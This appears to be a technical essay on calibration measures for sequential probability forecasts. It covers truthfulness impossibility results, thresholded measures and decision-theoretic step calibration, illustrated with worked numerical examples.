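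A forecaster that avoids such corrections risks letting the surplus or shortage grow. If either reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, 1 after a surplus and 0 after a shortage, so that no report can reduce the imbalance. By balancing these two risks, Ji and Gu show that an adversary can force every forecaster to have an expected smooth calibration error of at least 0.058/√T and a distance from calibration of at least half that. The same bounds hold for an adversary that fixes all outcomes in advance, provided it knows the forecaster's method.

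Under SSCE, even ordinary coin tosses force an error of order 1/√T, because corrections cannot remove the variation from the evaluator's random selection of rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the procedure of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also keeps SSCE within order 1/√T against any adversary, matching this lower bound.

| Measure | Lowest error known to be achievable against any adversary | Error an adversary can force on any forecaster |
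| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | Order $T^{-0.337}$ | Order $T^{-0.456}$ |
| Smooth calibration error | Order 1/√T | 0.058/√T |
| Distance from calibration | 2/√T + 1/T | 0.029/√T |
| SSCE | Order 1/√T | Order 1/√T |

All four errors can therefore tend to zero for a forecaster that has learned nothing about the events. This includes SSCE, even though it is approximately truthful, because truthfulness compares the reports one forecaster could make and does not rank forecasters by what they know.

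SSCE does penalize ignorance slightly. Suppose 10,000 outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. A forecaster who always predicts 1/2 has an ECE and a smooth calibration error of exactly zero, and an SSCE of about 0.002. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern scores zero on all three. The Brier score separates the two far more clearly, giving the first 0.25 and the second 0.

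## Why exact truthfulness is impossible in sequence, and how close a measure can come

SSCE keeps the expected error of truthful reports within a constant factor of the lowest achievable. Hartline and colleagues left open whether a measure for sequential forecasts could be exactly truthful, and Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound measure can be. For any such measure and any long enough sequence, there is some distribution of outcomes under which misreporting lowers the forecaster's expected error, even if the outcomes are independent. But the gain can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues also constructed complete and sound measures under which the expected error of truthful reports is within a factor very close to 1 of the lowest achievable.

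### Ten coins and ten certain events

Suppose a forecaster predicts ten tosses of a fair coin and then ten events that are certain to happen. The truthful reports are 1/2 for each toss and 1 for each certain event. With probability 1/1024, every toss gives 0. The reports of 1/2 then differ from the observed frequency by 0.5 and cover half the rounds, so the truthful forecaster has an ECE of 0.25. If the forecaster instead keeps reporting 1/2 in the last ten rounds, its ECE is zero, because the event happens in ten of the twenty rounds. A forecaster that does this only when every toss gives 0, and otherwise reports truthfully, lowers its expected ECE by 0.25/1024, or about 0.00024.

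Correcting ordinary chance errors lowers ECE by much more than this. The extreme case is useful because it hardly depends on the details of ECE. After ten zeros, the truthful record looks badly miscalibrated and the altered one perfectly calibrated, so it seems that any measure that can distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts would reward the misreport.

A full proof must also cover two cases that this argument leaves out. Completeness and soundness restrict a measure's average error over randomly drawn records, so a measure could satisfy both and still assign a peculiar error to one particular record. A measure may also depend on the order of the rounds.

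### The hybrid argument

Gokul and colleagues compare two ways of generating random records, each with T independent rounds.

- In the calibrated source, the outcome is a fair coin toss and the report is always 1/2.
- In the miscalibrated source, the outcome is also a fair coin toss, but the report is 1/2 when the outcome is 0 and 1 when the outcome is 1.

The miscalibrated source uses outcomes before they happen, so no forecaster could follow it. It serves only as a test case for the measure. When it reports 1/2, the event never happens, so a complete and sound measure must give it a higher expected error than the calibrated source once T is large enough.

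We can now replace the calibrated source with the miscalibrated one, one round at a time. Hybrid m takes its first m rounds from the miscalibrated source and the rest from the calibrated source. The expected error is higher for hybrid T than for hybrid 0, so it must rise at some step, say from hybrid m − 1 to hybrid m. These two hybrids differ only in round m, and only when the outcome there is 1. The report is then 1/2 in hybrid m − 1 and 1 in hybrid m. Since reporting 1 gives the higher error on average, there must be at least one history of the first m − 1 rounds after which reporting 1/2 when the outcome is 1 has a lower expected error than reporting 1.

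Each round of this history pairs either a report of 1/2 with the outcome 0 or a report of 1 with the outcome 1. A truthful forecaster could have produced it if the rounds with a report of 1/2 were fair coin tosses and the others were certain events. So let the outcomes be independent with exactly those probabilities, let the event in round m be certain, and let all later rounds be fair coin tosses. Suppose the forecaster reports truthfully, except that it says 1/2 instead of 1 in round m if the chosen history has occurred. This lowers its expected error after that history, which has a positive probability, and changes nothing after any other history, so truthful reporting is not optimal.

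Four rounds are enough to show this with ECE. The expected ECE of hybrids 0 to 4 is 0.188, 0.188, 0.188, 0.203 and 0.250, so the largest rise comes at the last step. Misreporting helps, for example, when a coin gives 0 and two certain events follow. If the fourth event is also certain, truthful reporting ends with an ECE of 0.125, while predicting 1/2 in the fourth round reduces it to zero. The coin gives 0 half the time, so the expected gain is 0.0625.

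The argument holds at any single record length at which a measure gives the calibrated source the lower expected error, and for any probability q in place of 1/2. An exactly truthful measure therefore cannot give the calibrated source the lower expected error at any length. The Brier score, for example, gives the calibrated source 0.25 and the miscalibrated one 0.125, because half of the miscalibrated source's reports are perfect.

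### How small the gain can be

The same proof gives a lower bound on the gain from misreporting. Let $\Delta_T(q)$ be the amount by which the miscalibrated source's expected error exceeds the calibrated source's when the repeated report is q. The error rises by $\Delta_T(q)$ over T steps, so at least one step contributes $\Delta_T(q)/T$. The hybrids at that step differ only when the outcome in round m is 1, which has probability q. Given that outcome, the misreport therefore has an average advantage of at least $\Delta_T(q)/(qT)$, and some history has at least the average. For the history to occur, every coin in it must give 0. Each does so with probability 1 − q, and there are at most T − 1 of them. Hence

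$$\text{largest gain} \;\ge\; \frac{(1-q)^{T-1}}{qT}\,\Delta_T(q).$$

For ECE with 20 rounds and q = 1/2, the difference $\Delta_T$ is 0.162 and the bound is about $3\times10^{-8}$. The forecaster with ten coins and ten certain events gains about 8,000 times the bound. The bound is therefore very loose for ECE, but it has the advantage of applying to every measure.

A smaller q makes the required history more likely, because a coin that rarely gives 1 often produces a long run of zeros. With q = 0.01, the factor $0.5^{T-1}$ becomes $0.99^{T-1}$. For a complete and sound measure and any fixed q, the difference $\Delta_T(q)$ stays above a positive constant on long records. Gokul and colleagues conclude that for every ρ below 1, the largest gain is eventually at least a constant times $\rho^T$. For example, no complete and sound measure can have a largest gain that keeps halving every thousand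 rounds. The theorem allows the gain to shrink a little more slowly, which would still make it negligible in practice.

### An impossibility with weaker requirements

The hybrid argument relies on the strict definitions of completeness and soundness. The weaker conditions of Haghtalab and colleagues mainly concern a forecaster that repeats a single value for coins of fixed bias. The miscalibrated source mixes reports of 1/2 and 1, so a measure could meet the weaker conditions without distinguishing this source from the calibrated one.

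Gokul and colleagues rule out exact truthfulness under the weaker conditions as well, using a different argument. Suppose every event has probability p, independently, and compare the truthful constant report p with a lower constant q. They prove that every exactly truthful measure satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(q,\dots,q;\,y)\bigr]\;\le\;\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cal}_T(p,\dots,p;\,y)\bigr].$$

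The factor on the right does not depend on the number of rounds, and for p = 3/4 and q = 1/2 it is 3. If the false report of 1/2 has an expected error of at least 0.06 on records of every length, then the truthful report of 3/4 has an expected error of at least 0.02 on them. This error does not tend to zero, so the measure is not complete even in the weaker sense. The factor is smaller when the two reports are closer. For 0.55 and 0.45 it is 1.49, so the truthful report has at least two thirds of the false report's expected error.

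The case of a single round shows where the factor comes from. An exactly truthful measure of one forecast is a non-negative proper scoring rule. Write $\ell(r,y)$ for its loss. Since q is less than p, we have $1-p\le\frac{p}{q}(1-q)$, and so

$$(1-p)\,\ell(q,0)+p\,\ell(q,1)\;\le\;\frac pq\bigl[(1-q)\,\ell(q,0)+q\,\ell(q,1)\bigr]\;\le\;\frac pq\bigl[(1-q)\,\ell(p,0)+q\,\ell(p,1)\bigr].$$

The last step holds because q is the best report when the probability is q. The right-hand side equals $\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}(1-p)\,\ell(p,0)+p\,\ell(p,1)$, which is at most the stated factor times the expected loss of reporting p.

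For longer records, Gokul and colleagues use induction. They split a truthful measure into a proper loss for the first round, a part that depends only on the outcomes, and a truthful measure of the other T − 1 rounds. To show that the split exists, they consider problems in which the first outcome determines the distribution of the later ones. This version of the theorem therefore assumes truthfulness for dependent outcomes, while the hybrid argument assumes it only for independent ones. They disclose that AI tools helped them develop and edit the proofs of the split and the inequality, and say they verified everything independently.

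Two self-published 2026 manuscripts by Pahan Dewasurendra, *No Perfectly Truthful Sequential Calibration Measure* and *Characterizing Perfect Truthfulness in Continuous Online Calibration*, contain related results. Gokul and colleagues describe them as independent work, closer to this version of the theorem than to the hybrid one because they also assume truthfulness for dependent outcomes and use conditions like those of Haghtalab and colleagues. Qiao and Zhao had earlier proved an impossibility for measures that protect people who act on forecasts, in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025).

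### Subtracting a threshold for chance errors

In the hybrid proof, the forecaster gains by misreporting only after histories in which chance makes truthful reports look badly miscalibrated. Gokul and colleagues therefore build a measure that ignores any error small enough to be due to chance. A truthful forecaster then almost always has zero error and so nothing to correct.

Take a base measure $\mathrm{Err}_T$ with values between 0 and 1, such as smooth calibration error, and a threshold $\tau_T$ that shrinks to zero as the record grows. The new measure subtracts the threshold and replaces negative results with zero:

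$$\mathrm{Cal}^{\mathrm{add}}_T(r,y)=\max\bigl(\mathrm{Err}_T(r,y)-\tau_T,\;0\bigr).$$

The same threshold has to cover the truthful forecaster's chance error for every distribution of outcomes, whether independent or not. Gokul and colleagues call this requirement uniform completeness. A base measure satisfies it if there are thresholds $\tau_T$ and factors $\eta_T$, both tending to zero, such that for every T and every distribution

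$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\mathrm{Err}_T(p^*,y)-\tau_T,\,0)\bigr]\le\eta_T\,\bar V_T,\qquad \bar V_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_t^*(1-p_t^*)\bigr].$$

Here $\bar V_T$ is the average variance of the outcomes, which is at most 1/4 and equals the truthful forecaster's expected Brier score. Ordinary completeness does not imply uniform completeness, because it covers only independent draws from a single distribution and lets the error vanish at a different rate for each distribution. ECE satisfies neither condition, because a truthful forecaster's ECE can stay at 1/3 or more no matter how long the record grows.

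The truthful forecaster's expected error is at most $\eta_T\bar V_T \le \eta_T/4$, and no strategy can have an error below zero. Misreporting can therefore reduce the expected error by at most $\eta_T/4$, so the measure is additively truthful.

This argument does not limit the ratio between the two errors. In the repeated three-round blocks, a forecaster that corrects its past errors has a smooth calibration error of exactly zero, so its error under the new measure is also exactly zero. On a long record, the truthful forecaster has a tiny chance of exceeding the threshold, and its expected error is then infinitely many times larger. The remedy is to add a small multiple $\lambda_T$ of the Brier score, which no strategy can bring to zero when outcomes are uncertain:

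$$\mathrm{Cal}^{\mathrm{mult}}_T(r,y)=\max\bigl(\mathrm{Err}_T(r,y)-\tau_T,\;0\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_T}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-y_t)^2 .$$

The truthful forecaster's expected error is now at most $(\eta_T+\lambda_T)\bar V_T$. Because the Brier score is proper, no strategy can expect a lower one than the truthful forecaster's $\bar V_T$, so every strategy's total expected error is at least $\lambda_T\bar V_T$. Dividing the two bounds shows that the measure is multiplicatively truthful with factor

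$$1+\frac{\eta_T}{\lambda_T}.$$

If $\bar V_T$ is zero, the truthful forecaster always predicts correctly and its error is zero, so the guarantee holds in that case too.

If $\lambda_T$ also tends to zero, the measure keeps the completeness and soundness of the base measure. For calibrated forecasts, the threshold can only reduce the error, and the squared term adds at most $\lambda_T/4$ on average. For miscalibrated forecasts, the threshold removes at most $\tau_T$, which tends to zero and so cannot cancel an error that stays above a positive constant.

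### The guarantee for smooth calibration error

Truthful reports have a smooth calibration error of order 1/√T at most, so a threshold that shrinks more slowly than 1/√T will eventually exceed almost every chance error. Gokul and colleagues use $\tau_T=\lambda_T=T^{-\alpha}$ for a fixed exponent α between 0 and 1/2. They prove that smooth calibration error is then uniformly complete with $\eta_T=\exp(-T^{1-2\alpha}/32)$ for sufficiently large T, which gives the factor

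$$1+T^{\alpha}\exp\!\left(-\frac{T^{1-2\alpha}}{32}\right).$$

A smaller α gives a factor closer to 1 but a higher threshold. By comparison, the smallest constant proved for SSCE is in the tens of thousands.

The result nearly matches the lower bound from the hybrid argument. Without the squared term, the possible gain is at most $\frac14\exp(-T^{1-2\alpha}/32)$, and the evaluator can choose α arbitrarily close to zero. The lower bound implies only that the gain cannot shrink as fast as $\exp(-cT)$ for any positive constant c.

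How long a record has to be before the formula applies depends on α. The proof requires $T\tau_T^2$ to be at least 200, which for α = 1/4 means at least 40,000 rounds. For shorter records there is still the inequality from which Gokul and colleagues derive the formula. It holds whenever $\tau$ is at most 0.8 and $Q=T\tau^2$ is at least 8:

$$\Pr\bigl[\mathrm{smCE}(p^*,y)\ge\tau\bigr]\le\tfrac32\,Q\,e^{-Q/16}\,\bar V_T .$$

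Smooth calibration error never exceeds 1, so this also bounds the expected excess over the threshold. The table shows both versions for α = 1/4.

| Rounds | Threshold | Factor from the formula | Does the proof of the formula apply? | Factor from the underlying inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 1.44 | No | 3.90 |
| 40,000 | 0.071 | 1.03 | Yes | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 1 + 10⁻¹² | Yes | 1 + 10⁻²² |

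For 10,000 rounds, then, the proof guarantees a factor of 3.90, not 1.44. Both factors reflect the limits of the proof more than any real opportunity to gain. If the outcomes are 10,000 fair coin tosses, the truthful forecaster exceeds the threshold of 0.1 only if at least 6,000 or at most 4,000 tosses give 1, which has a probability below $10^{-86}$.

### A simpler proof for the kernel error

The Laplace-kernel calibration error gives a much better guarantee on short records, and the proof is short enough to give in full. Apart from a constant factor, its square is

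$$\mathrm{kCE}(r,y)^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_s-r_s)(y_t-r_t)\,e^{-\lvert r_s-r_t\rvert}.$$

Errors at nearby reports can cancel, because the exponential weight is close to 1 when two reports are close. For truthful reports, every term with s different from t averages zero, since the later of the two errors averages zero given everything before it. Only the terms with s = t remain, so the expected square is exactly $\bar V_T/T$. For any x ≥ 0 we also have

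$$\max(x-\tau,\,0)\le\frac{x^2}{4\tau},$$

because $x^2-4\tau x+4\tau^2$ is the square of x − 2τ. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\mathrm{kCE}(p^*,y)-\tau,\,0)\bigr]\le\frac{\bar V_T}{4T\tau}.$$

With $\tau_T=\lambda_T=T^{-1/4}$, the multiplicative factor is 1 + 1/(4√T) for records of every length. It is 1.014 for 300 rounds and 1.0025 for 10,000. A longer proof by Gokul and colleagues, with an exponential bound, reduces the excess above 1 to about $10^{-8}$ for 10,000 rounds. The kernel error is at least a third of the smooth calibration error, so it detects every kind of miscalibration that smooth calibration error does.

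The short proof also allows a lower threshold. If $\tau_T$ and $\lambda_T$ are both 5/√T, the factor is 1.01 at every length. The threshold is then 0.05 for 10,000 rounds and 0.005 for a million. The value for 10,000 rounds is half of what the exponent 1/4 gives.

Gokul and colleagues extend the construction to other measures by bounding them in terms of the kernel error, but this requires a higher threshold. With the same exponent of 1/4, the lower distance from calibration needs a threshold of $6T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.6 for 10,000 rounds and 0.19 for a million. Interval calibration error needs about $9.8\,T^{-1/8}$, which exceeds the measure's maximum value of 1 until the record has about 85 million rounds. On shorter records, the calibration part is zero for every forecaster and only the squared term remains. Many measures can therefore be made approximately truthful in principle, but smooth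 calibration error and the kernel error are the only practical ones so far.

### What the threshold hides

One objection to the construction is that the threshold hides real miscalibration as well as chance errors. As an example, suppose three forecasters each repeat one value for 10,000 fair coin tosses. The base measure is smooth calibration error, and the threshold and the weight on squared error are both 0.1.

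| Report | Smooth calibration error | Excess over 0.1 | Squared term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| 0.58 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| 0.65 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.0273 | 0.0773 |

The forecaster that says 0.58 is clearly miscalibrated, with an error about twenty times what chance would produce, but the measure gives it almost no penalty. Soundness guarantees only that the measure will eventually penalize the error. With a threshold of $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ rounds, a constant bias of $b$ exceeds the threshold once $T$ is greater than $1/b^4$, which is about 24,000 rounds for a bias of 0.08 and more than six million for a bias of 0.02.

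Some of this loss is unavoidable. Hartline and colleagues proved that no measure can reliably detect errors much smaller than 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. A threshold of that order therefore hides little that an evaluator could have found by other means. Errors between 0.01 and 0.1 are hidden because of this particular guarantee. The kernel error with a threshold of 5/√T narrows that range considerably, since a constant bias b crosses the threshold after $25/b^2$ rounds, or about 62,500 for a bias of 0.02. An evaluator can also publish the base error without the threshold, as long as nobody uses it to choose or reward forecasters.

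### What the squared term does

Below the threshold, the measure is the Brier score multiplied by $\lambda_T$. Without this squared term, a forecaster could misreport without penalty as long as its calibration error stayed below the threshold, though it would gain almost nothing by doing so. The squared term gives it an incentive to report truthfully.

In the 300-round example with interleaved blocks, the threshold and weight for α = 1/4 are both 0.24. Truthful reports have an expected total of 0.020, and the correcting forecaster has 0.040, although its smooth calibration error is zero. In the version with three long blocks, where the correcting forecaster needs only about eight misreports, the totals are 0.0200 for truthful reports and 0.0216 for the correcting forecaster. Pooling also raises the expected total. For 10,000 events with probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, always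 reporting 0.5 adds about 0.0009, roughly a thousand times the penalty under ATB.

Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that evaluators who want to identify expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small. They also show that a simple procedure can improve the calibration of any sequence of forecasts without losing that expertise, so a forecaster need not worsen the squared term to lower the calibration term.

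The squared term cannot make truthful forecasting optimal after every history, because that would contradict the impossibility theorem. Take 500 fair coin tosses followed by 500 certain events, with α = 1/4. The threshold is 0.178, so the truthful forecaster exceeds it if at most 72 of the tosses give 1. Each time the forecaster then says 1/2 about a certain event, the calibration part falls by 0.0005 and the squared part rises by only 0.00004, until the forecaster is back below the threshold. Misreporting therefore improves the score after such a history, but the probability of an imbalance this large in either direction is below $10^{-54}$.

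On short records, the squared term also brings back the main defect of the Brier score as a calibration measure. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 0.5 for 10,000 fair coin tosses, and another says 0.92 for 10,000 events that all happen. The calibrated forecaster scores 0.025, which is worse than the other's 0.0006, because the other's bias of 0.08 is below the threshold. Over a million rounds, the threshold falls enough to reverse the ranking, and the calibrated forecaster scores 0.008 to the other's 0.049. On shorter records, an evaluator comparing forecasters on different questions may be measuring how hard the questions were.

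## Measures that also protect people who act on the forecasts

Smooth calibration error, on which SSCE and the thresholded measures rely, lets errors at nearby reports offset one another. This can hide errors that matter to someone whose decision changes between those reports. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao proved that no complete measure can both protect such people and be truthful for every distribution of outcomes. But their own measure, subsampled step calibration, does both approximately if the true probabilities include a little random noise.

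### A precaution with a cost

Suppose a fruit grower can run heaters on a cold night for 50 dollars, and a frost without heaters costs her 100 dollars. If frost has probability p, leaving the heaters off costs 100p dollars on average, so she should run them when p is above 0.5. In general, the cutoff probability is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

The grower wants to treat the forecasts as the true probabilities. Her regret is her average nightly cost when she follows them, minus the average nightly cost of the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is to run the heaters either every night or never. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, her regret is never positive, whatever her costs.

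Now suppose the forecast is 0.49 on half the nights, all of which turn out frosty, and 0.51 on the other half, which all stay mild. She leaves the heaters off on the frosty nights and runs them on the mild ones, which costs her an average of 75 dollars a night. Always running them or never running them would have cost 50, so her regret is 25 dollars a night. The ECE is 0.51, but the smooth calibration error is only 0.005. As the forecasts move closer to 0.5, the smooth calibration error tends to zero, but her regret stays at 25 dollars.

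A less extreme example has the same problem. If frost comes on 60 percent of the 0.49 nights and 40 percent of the 0.51 nights, the smooth error is 0.001 and her regret is still 5 dollars. The Brier score barely reflects the problem either. In the extreme case it is 0.260, compared with 0.250 for a constant forecast of 0.5, which would have caused no regret. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in *U-Calibration* (2023) that optimizing forecasts for a single scoring rule cannot guarantee low regret for every user.

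The grower could protect herself by running the heaters with a probability that rises gradually as the forecast passes the cut-off. Her behavior then varies slowly with the forecast, so smooth calibration error limits her regret. If the probability rises over a well-chosen range of forecasts and the smooth calibration error is below 1/16, her expected regret, as a share of the loss, is at most half the square root of that error. In the extreme example, this bound is 3.6 dollars.

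Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. For their measure, they recommend roughly that users round the forecast to a suitable precision and then treat it as the true probability. They argue that this is a mild demand because users control their own behavior. But a user who acts on the exact forecast gets no guarantee.

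### Regret for every user at once

An evaluator seldom knows the users' costs. Consider a user with cut-off α, and measure her costs as a share of the loss. Let $N_-$ and $N_+$ be the numbers of reports below and above α, and $X_-$ and $X_+$ the numbers of events in those rounds. She pays α in each of the $N_+$ rounds and 1 for each of the $X_-$ events. Her regret per round, compared first with always taking the precaution and then with never taking it, is

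$$\frac{X_--\alpha N_-}{T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha N_+-X_+}{T}.$$

For the grower, both equal 0.25.

U-calibration error covers every user whose gains and losses are bounded, including those with more than two possible actions. It is between two and four times the largest regret of any cut-off user, so checking the cut-off users is enough. Qiao and Zhao call a measure decision-theoretic if it is at least a fixed fraction of the U-calibration error, so a low value guarantees low regret for all these users.

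Swap regret is a stricter benchmark, which lets the user replace each of her actions separately in hindsight. The grower could have run the heaters on the 0.49 nights and left them off on the others, for an average of 25 dollars, so her swap regret is 50. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals the payoff a user would gain from recalibrated forecasts. Hu and Wu, in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), define a calibration error as the largest swap regret over all bounded decision tasks.

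The swap regret of users who act on the exact forecasts is at most twice the ECE, but ECE can stay high even when the forecasts are calibrated. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both limit this regret and give every calibrated forecaster an error that tends to zero as the record grows. They use the events with probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, for which truthful forecasts never repeat. In hindsight, a user whose loss is the squared error of her action could therefore have replaced each forecast with its outcome. Her swap regret stays at about 0.24 per round however long the record grows, even though the forecasts are calibrated. The fixed-policy benchmark used in U-calibration avoids this problem.

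### Step calibration

To compute the step calibration error, sort the rounds by report and keep a running total of outcome minus report. The error is the largest absolute value of this total, divided by T:

$$\mathrm{stepCE}(r,y)=\sup_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\ \frac1T\,\Bigl\lvert\sum_{t:\,r_t\le\alpha}(y_t-r_t)\Bigr\rvert .$$

In the invented record of ten forecasts, the running total is 0.4 after the reports of 0.2, then −0.4, 0.5 and −0.3. The largest of these in absolute value is 0.5, so the step calibration error is 0.5/10 = 0.05. ATB averages the squares of such totals instead of taking the largest.

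The link to regret follows from comparing the reports with the cut-off. Every report below α is smaller than α, so

$$X_--\alpha N_-\;\le\sum_{t:\,r_t<\alpha}(y_t-r_t),$$

and the right-hand side is one of the running totals. Similarly, $\alpha N_+-X_+$ is at most the sum of $r_t-y_t$ over the reports above α, which is the difference between two running totals. No cut-off user's regret can therefore exceed twice the step calibration error. The grower's forecasts have a step error of 0.255, so this measure, unlike smooth calibration error, reveals her problem.

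In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose a similar measure, cutoff calibration error, which checks calibration over intervals of forecasts. They point out that evaluators often cannot estimate ECE from data and that distance from calibration gives decision makers no guarantee.

Step calibration alone does not stop a forecaster from correcting past errors. In the 300-round example, truthful reports have an expected step error of 0.013, and the correcting forecaster again has zero. Qiao and Zhao therefore apply the remedy that Haghtalab and colleagues used for SSCE, averaging the error over random subsets K of the rounds:

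$$\mathrm{stepCE}^{\mathrm{sub}}(r,y)=\mathbb{E}_K\left[\sup_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\ \frac1T\,\Bigl\lvert\sum_{t\in K:\,r_t\le\alpha}(y_t-r_t)\Bigr\rvert\right].$$

Both forecasters then have an expected error of 0.0094, as they do under SSCE. The subsampled error is always at least half the plain error and exceeds half the plain error by at most order 1/√T. A cut-off user's regret is therefore at most four times the subsampled error.

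### Hedging

Random subsets alone would not make U-calibration error truthful, because forecasters can also lower the error by exaggerating their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao give an example with independent events that have probability 1/5 in the first half of the record and 4/5 in the second.

Over 10,000 rounds with truthful reports, a user whose cut-off is just above 1/5 skips the precaution throughout the first half, where 1,000 events are expected. If chance produces more than that, she would have done better by always taking the precaution. The largest regret across all cut-offs averages about 0.002.

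A forecaster who reports 2/5 and 3/5 instead leaves a wide margin for random variation in the outcomes. Users have regret only if the observed frequencies are very unusual, which has a probability below $10^{-80}$. Selecting a random subset changes little, because the strategy does not depend on errors cancelling out.

These reports are still worse for some users. With a cut-off of 0.3, a user who follows them always takes the precaution and loses 0.30 per round. If she had the true probabilities, she would take it only in the second half and lose about 0.25 per round. Her regret is zero because it measures her loss relative to a fixed policy, not relative to what she could have done with better forecasts.

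Step calibration penalizes hedging because it compares the outcomes with the reports instead of with the cut-off. The hedged reports have a step error of about 0.1, while truthful reports average 0.004.

### Why no measure can always do both

In Qiao and Zhao's impossibility proof, each event's probability depends on the earlier outcomes. The probability starts at 1/2, then rises after an event and falls after a non-event, and each change is half the size of the one before. For example, if the event happens in round 1 but not in rounds 2 and 3, the first four probabilities might be 0.5, 0.51, 0.505 and 0.5025.

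The later moves are too small to bring the probability back past any earlier value, so it ends above every report followed by an event and below every report followed by a non-event. A user whose cut-off is this final value skips the precaution before every event and takes it before every non-event. Her regret is about a quarter of the loss or more, although the forecaster told the truth every time.

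A decision-theoretic measure must therefore give these truthful reports an error that stays above a positive constant. Suppose the forecaster instead always predicts 1/2. If the first move is small enough, the outcomes are almost indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, so a complete measure must give this forecaster an error that tends to zero. Misreporting therefore lowers the error by a constant amount per round.

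This conflict is much more severe than the one Gokul and colleagues found, where the gain could be negligible. It also means that SSCE, which is complete and approximately truthful, cannot be decision-theoretic and so cannot protect users.

The grower's forecasts show that a complete decision-theoretic measure must also be discontinuous. Changing every report from 0.49 or 0.51 to 0.5 makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated, so the measure must fall from a constant to nearly zero. It must fall this way however close to 0.5 the original reports were.

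The table gives the gaps that Qiao and Zhao prove for U-calibration error. They apply with or without random subsets.

| Outcomes | Best strategy's expected error | Truthful forecaster's expected error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities that move by ever smaller steps | At most order 1/√T | At least a constant |
| Independent, with probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5 | Exponentially small in T | At least order 1/√T |
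| The same, with noise of fixed size in each probability | Exponentially small in T | At least order $T^{-2/3}$ |

### Truthfulness when the probabilities carry noise

The gap in the first row requires extremely precise control of the probabilities. Qiao and Zhao limit this control in a smoothed setting, where each true probability is drawn at random from a distribution with density at most 1/c, such as the uniform distribution on an interval of width c. The distribution may depend on earlier outcomes, and the forecaster sees the drawn probability before reporting.

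In this setting, they prove that the truthful forecaster's expected subsampled step error is at most

$$O\bigl(\sqrt{\log(1/c)}\bigr)\times\text{the lowest achievable error}\;+\;\frac{\mathrm{polylog}(T/c)}{T},$$

where polylog stands for a fixed power of the logarithm. If the outcomes are independent, truthful reporting is within a constant factor of the optimum even without noise, and the second term disappears.

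Part of the proof carries over from SSCE. The step with α = 1 includes every report, so the subsampled step error is at least the absolute total error on the selected rounds, divided by T. Haghtalab and colleagues had already shown that no strategy can make this lower bound small when the accumulated variance V is large.

For the truthful forecaster, start with independent outcomes and sort the rounds by their true probabilities. The running total is then a random walk whose final variance is V. Kolmogorov's inequality says that its largest absolute value M reaches any level τ with probability at most V/τ², so

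$$\mathbb{E}[M]\le\int_0^\infty\min\Bigl(1,\frac{V}{\tau^2}\Bigr)d\tau=2\sqrt V .$$

Since V is at most T/4, the truthful step error is at most 1/√T on average. Random subsets do not change the order of this bound.

When later probabilities depend on earlier outcomes, nobody can sort the rounds in advance, so the proof starts with about 1/c evenly spaced cut points. The largest of that many running totals is typically about √log(1/c) times as large as a single one. For cut points in between, the proof adds the errors in intervals of width c/2, c/4 and so on. Because of the noise, each halving also halves the maximum expected share of rounds in an interval, so the added errors shrink fast enough that the order of the bound doesn't change. Records with little variance require the same doubling epochs as SSCE.

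The factor √log(1/c) is the best possible for this measure, because probabilities that move in larger steps, with many rounds at each step, can still make it necessary. However, the constants in the proved bound are large, with √V multiplied by 547√ln(1/c) + 1161. With c = 0.01 and outcomes as uncertain as coin tosses, the bound on the truthful error falls below 1 only after about 1.8 million rounds. On shorter records, the theorem gives no useful limit on how much a forecaster could gain.

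### Is the noise realistic?

Qiao and Zhao interpret the noise as side information that changes the forecaster's belief about an event. For instance, a weather forecaster might combine temperature, pressure and humidity readings that vary continuously, so nobody could predict the forecaster's next probability to many decimal places. The assumption seems reasonable in such cases. The size of the noise matters little, because √ln(1/c) is 2.1 for c = 0.01 and only 6.1 for c = 10⁻¹⁶.

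The assumption fails when an event is certain or when the same probability recurs exactly, as with repeated tosses of a fair coin. This does no harm if the true probabilities can take only a few values, because then only that many cut points matter and the first step of the proof covers them without noise. Noise is also unnecessary when outcomes are independent.

The constant gap requires probabilities that depend on every past outcome with ever greater precision. If the probability first moves by 0.01, its moves after about 50 rounds are too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent near 1/2. I would therefore treat the impossibility result as a limit on what researchers can prove for all distributions, not as a practical reason to avoid decision-theoretic measures.

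### What each measure guarantees

| | ECE | SSCE | Subsampled step calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret of a cut-off user, as a share of the loss | At most the ECE | Can stay near 1/4 while SSCE tends to zero | At most four times the measured error |
| Swap regret of a user who acts on the exact forecasts | At most twice the ECE | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Error of calibrated forecasts on long records | Can stay above a constant | Tends to zero | Tends to zero |
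| Truthful for independent outcomes | No, the gap can be constant | Within a constant factor | Within a constant factor |
| Truthful when outcomes depend on earlier ones | No | Within a constant factor | Within order √log(1/c) with noise, apart from a small added term, but not in general without it |
| Effect of tiny changes in the reports | Can be large | Small | Can be large |

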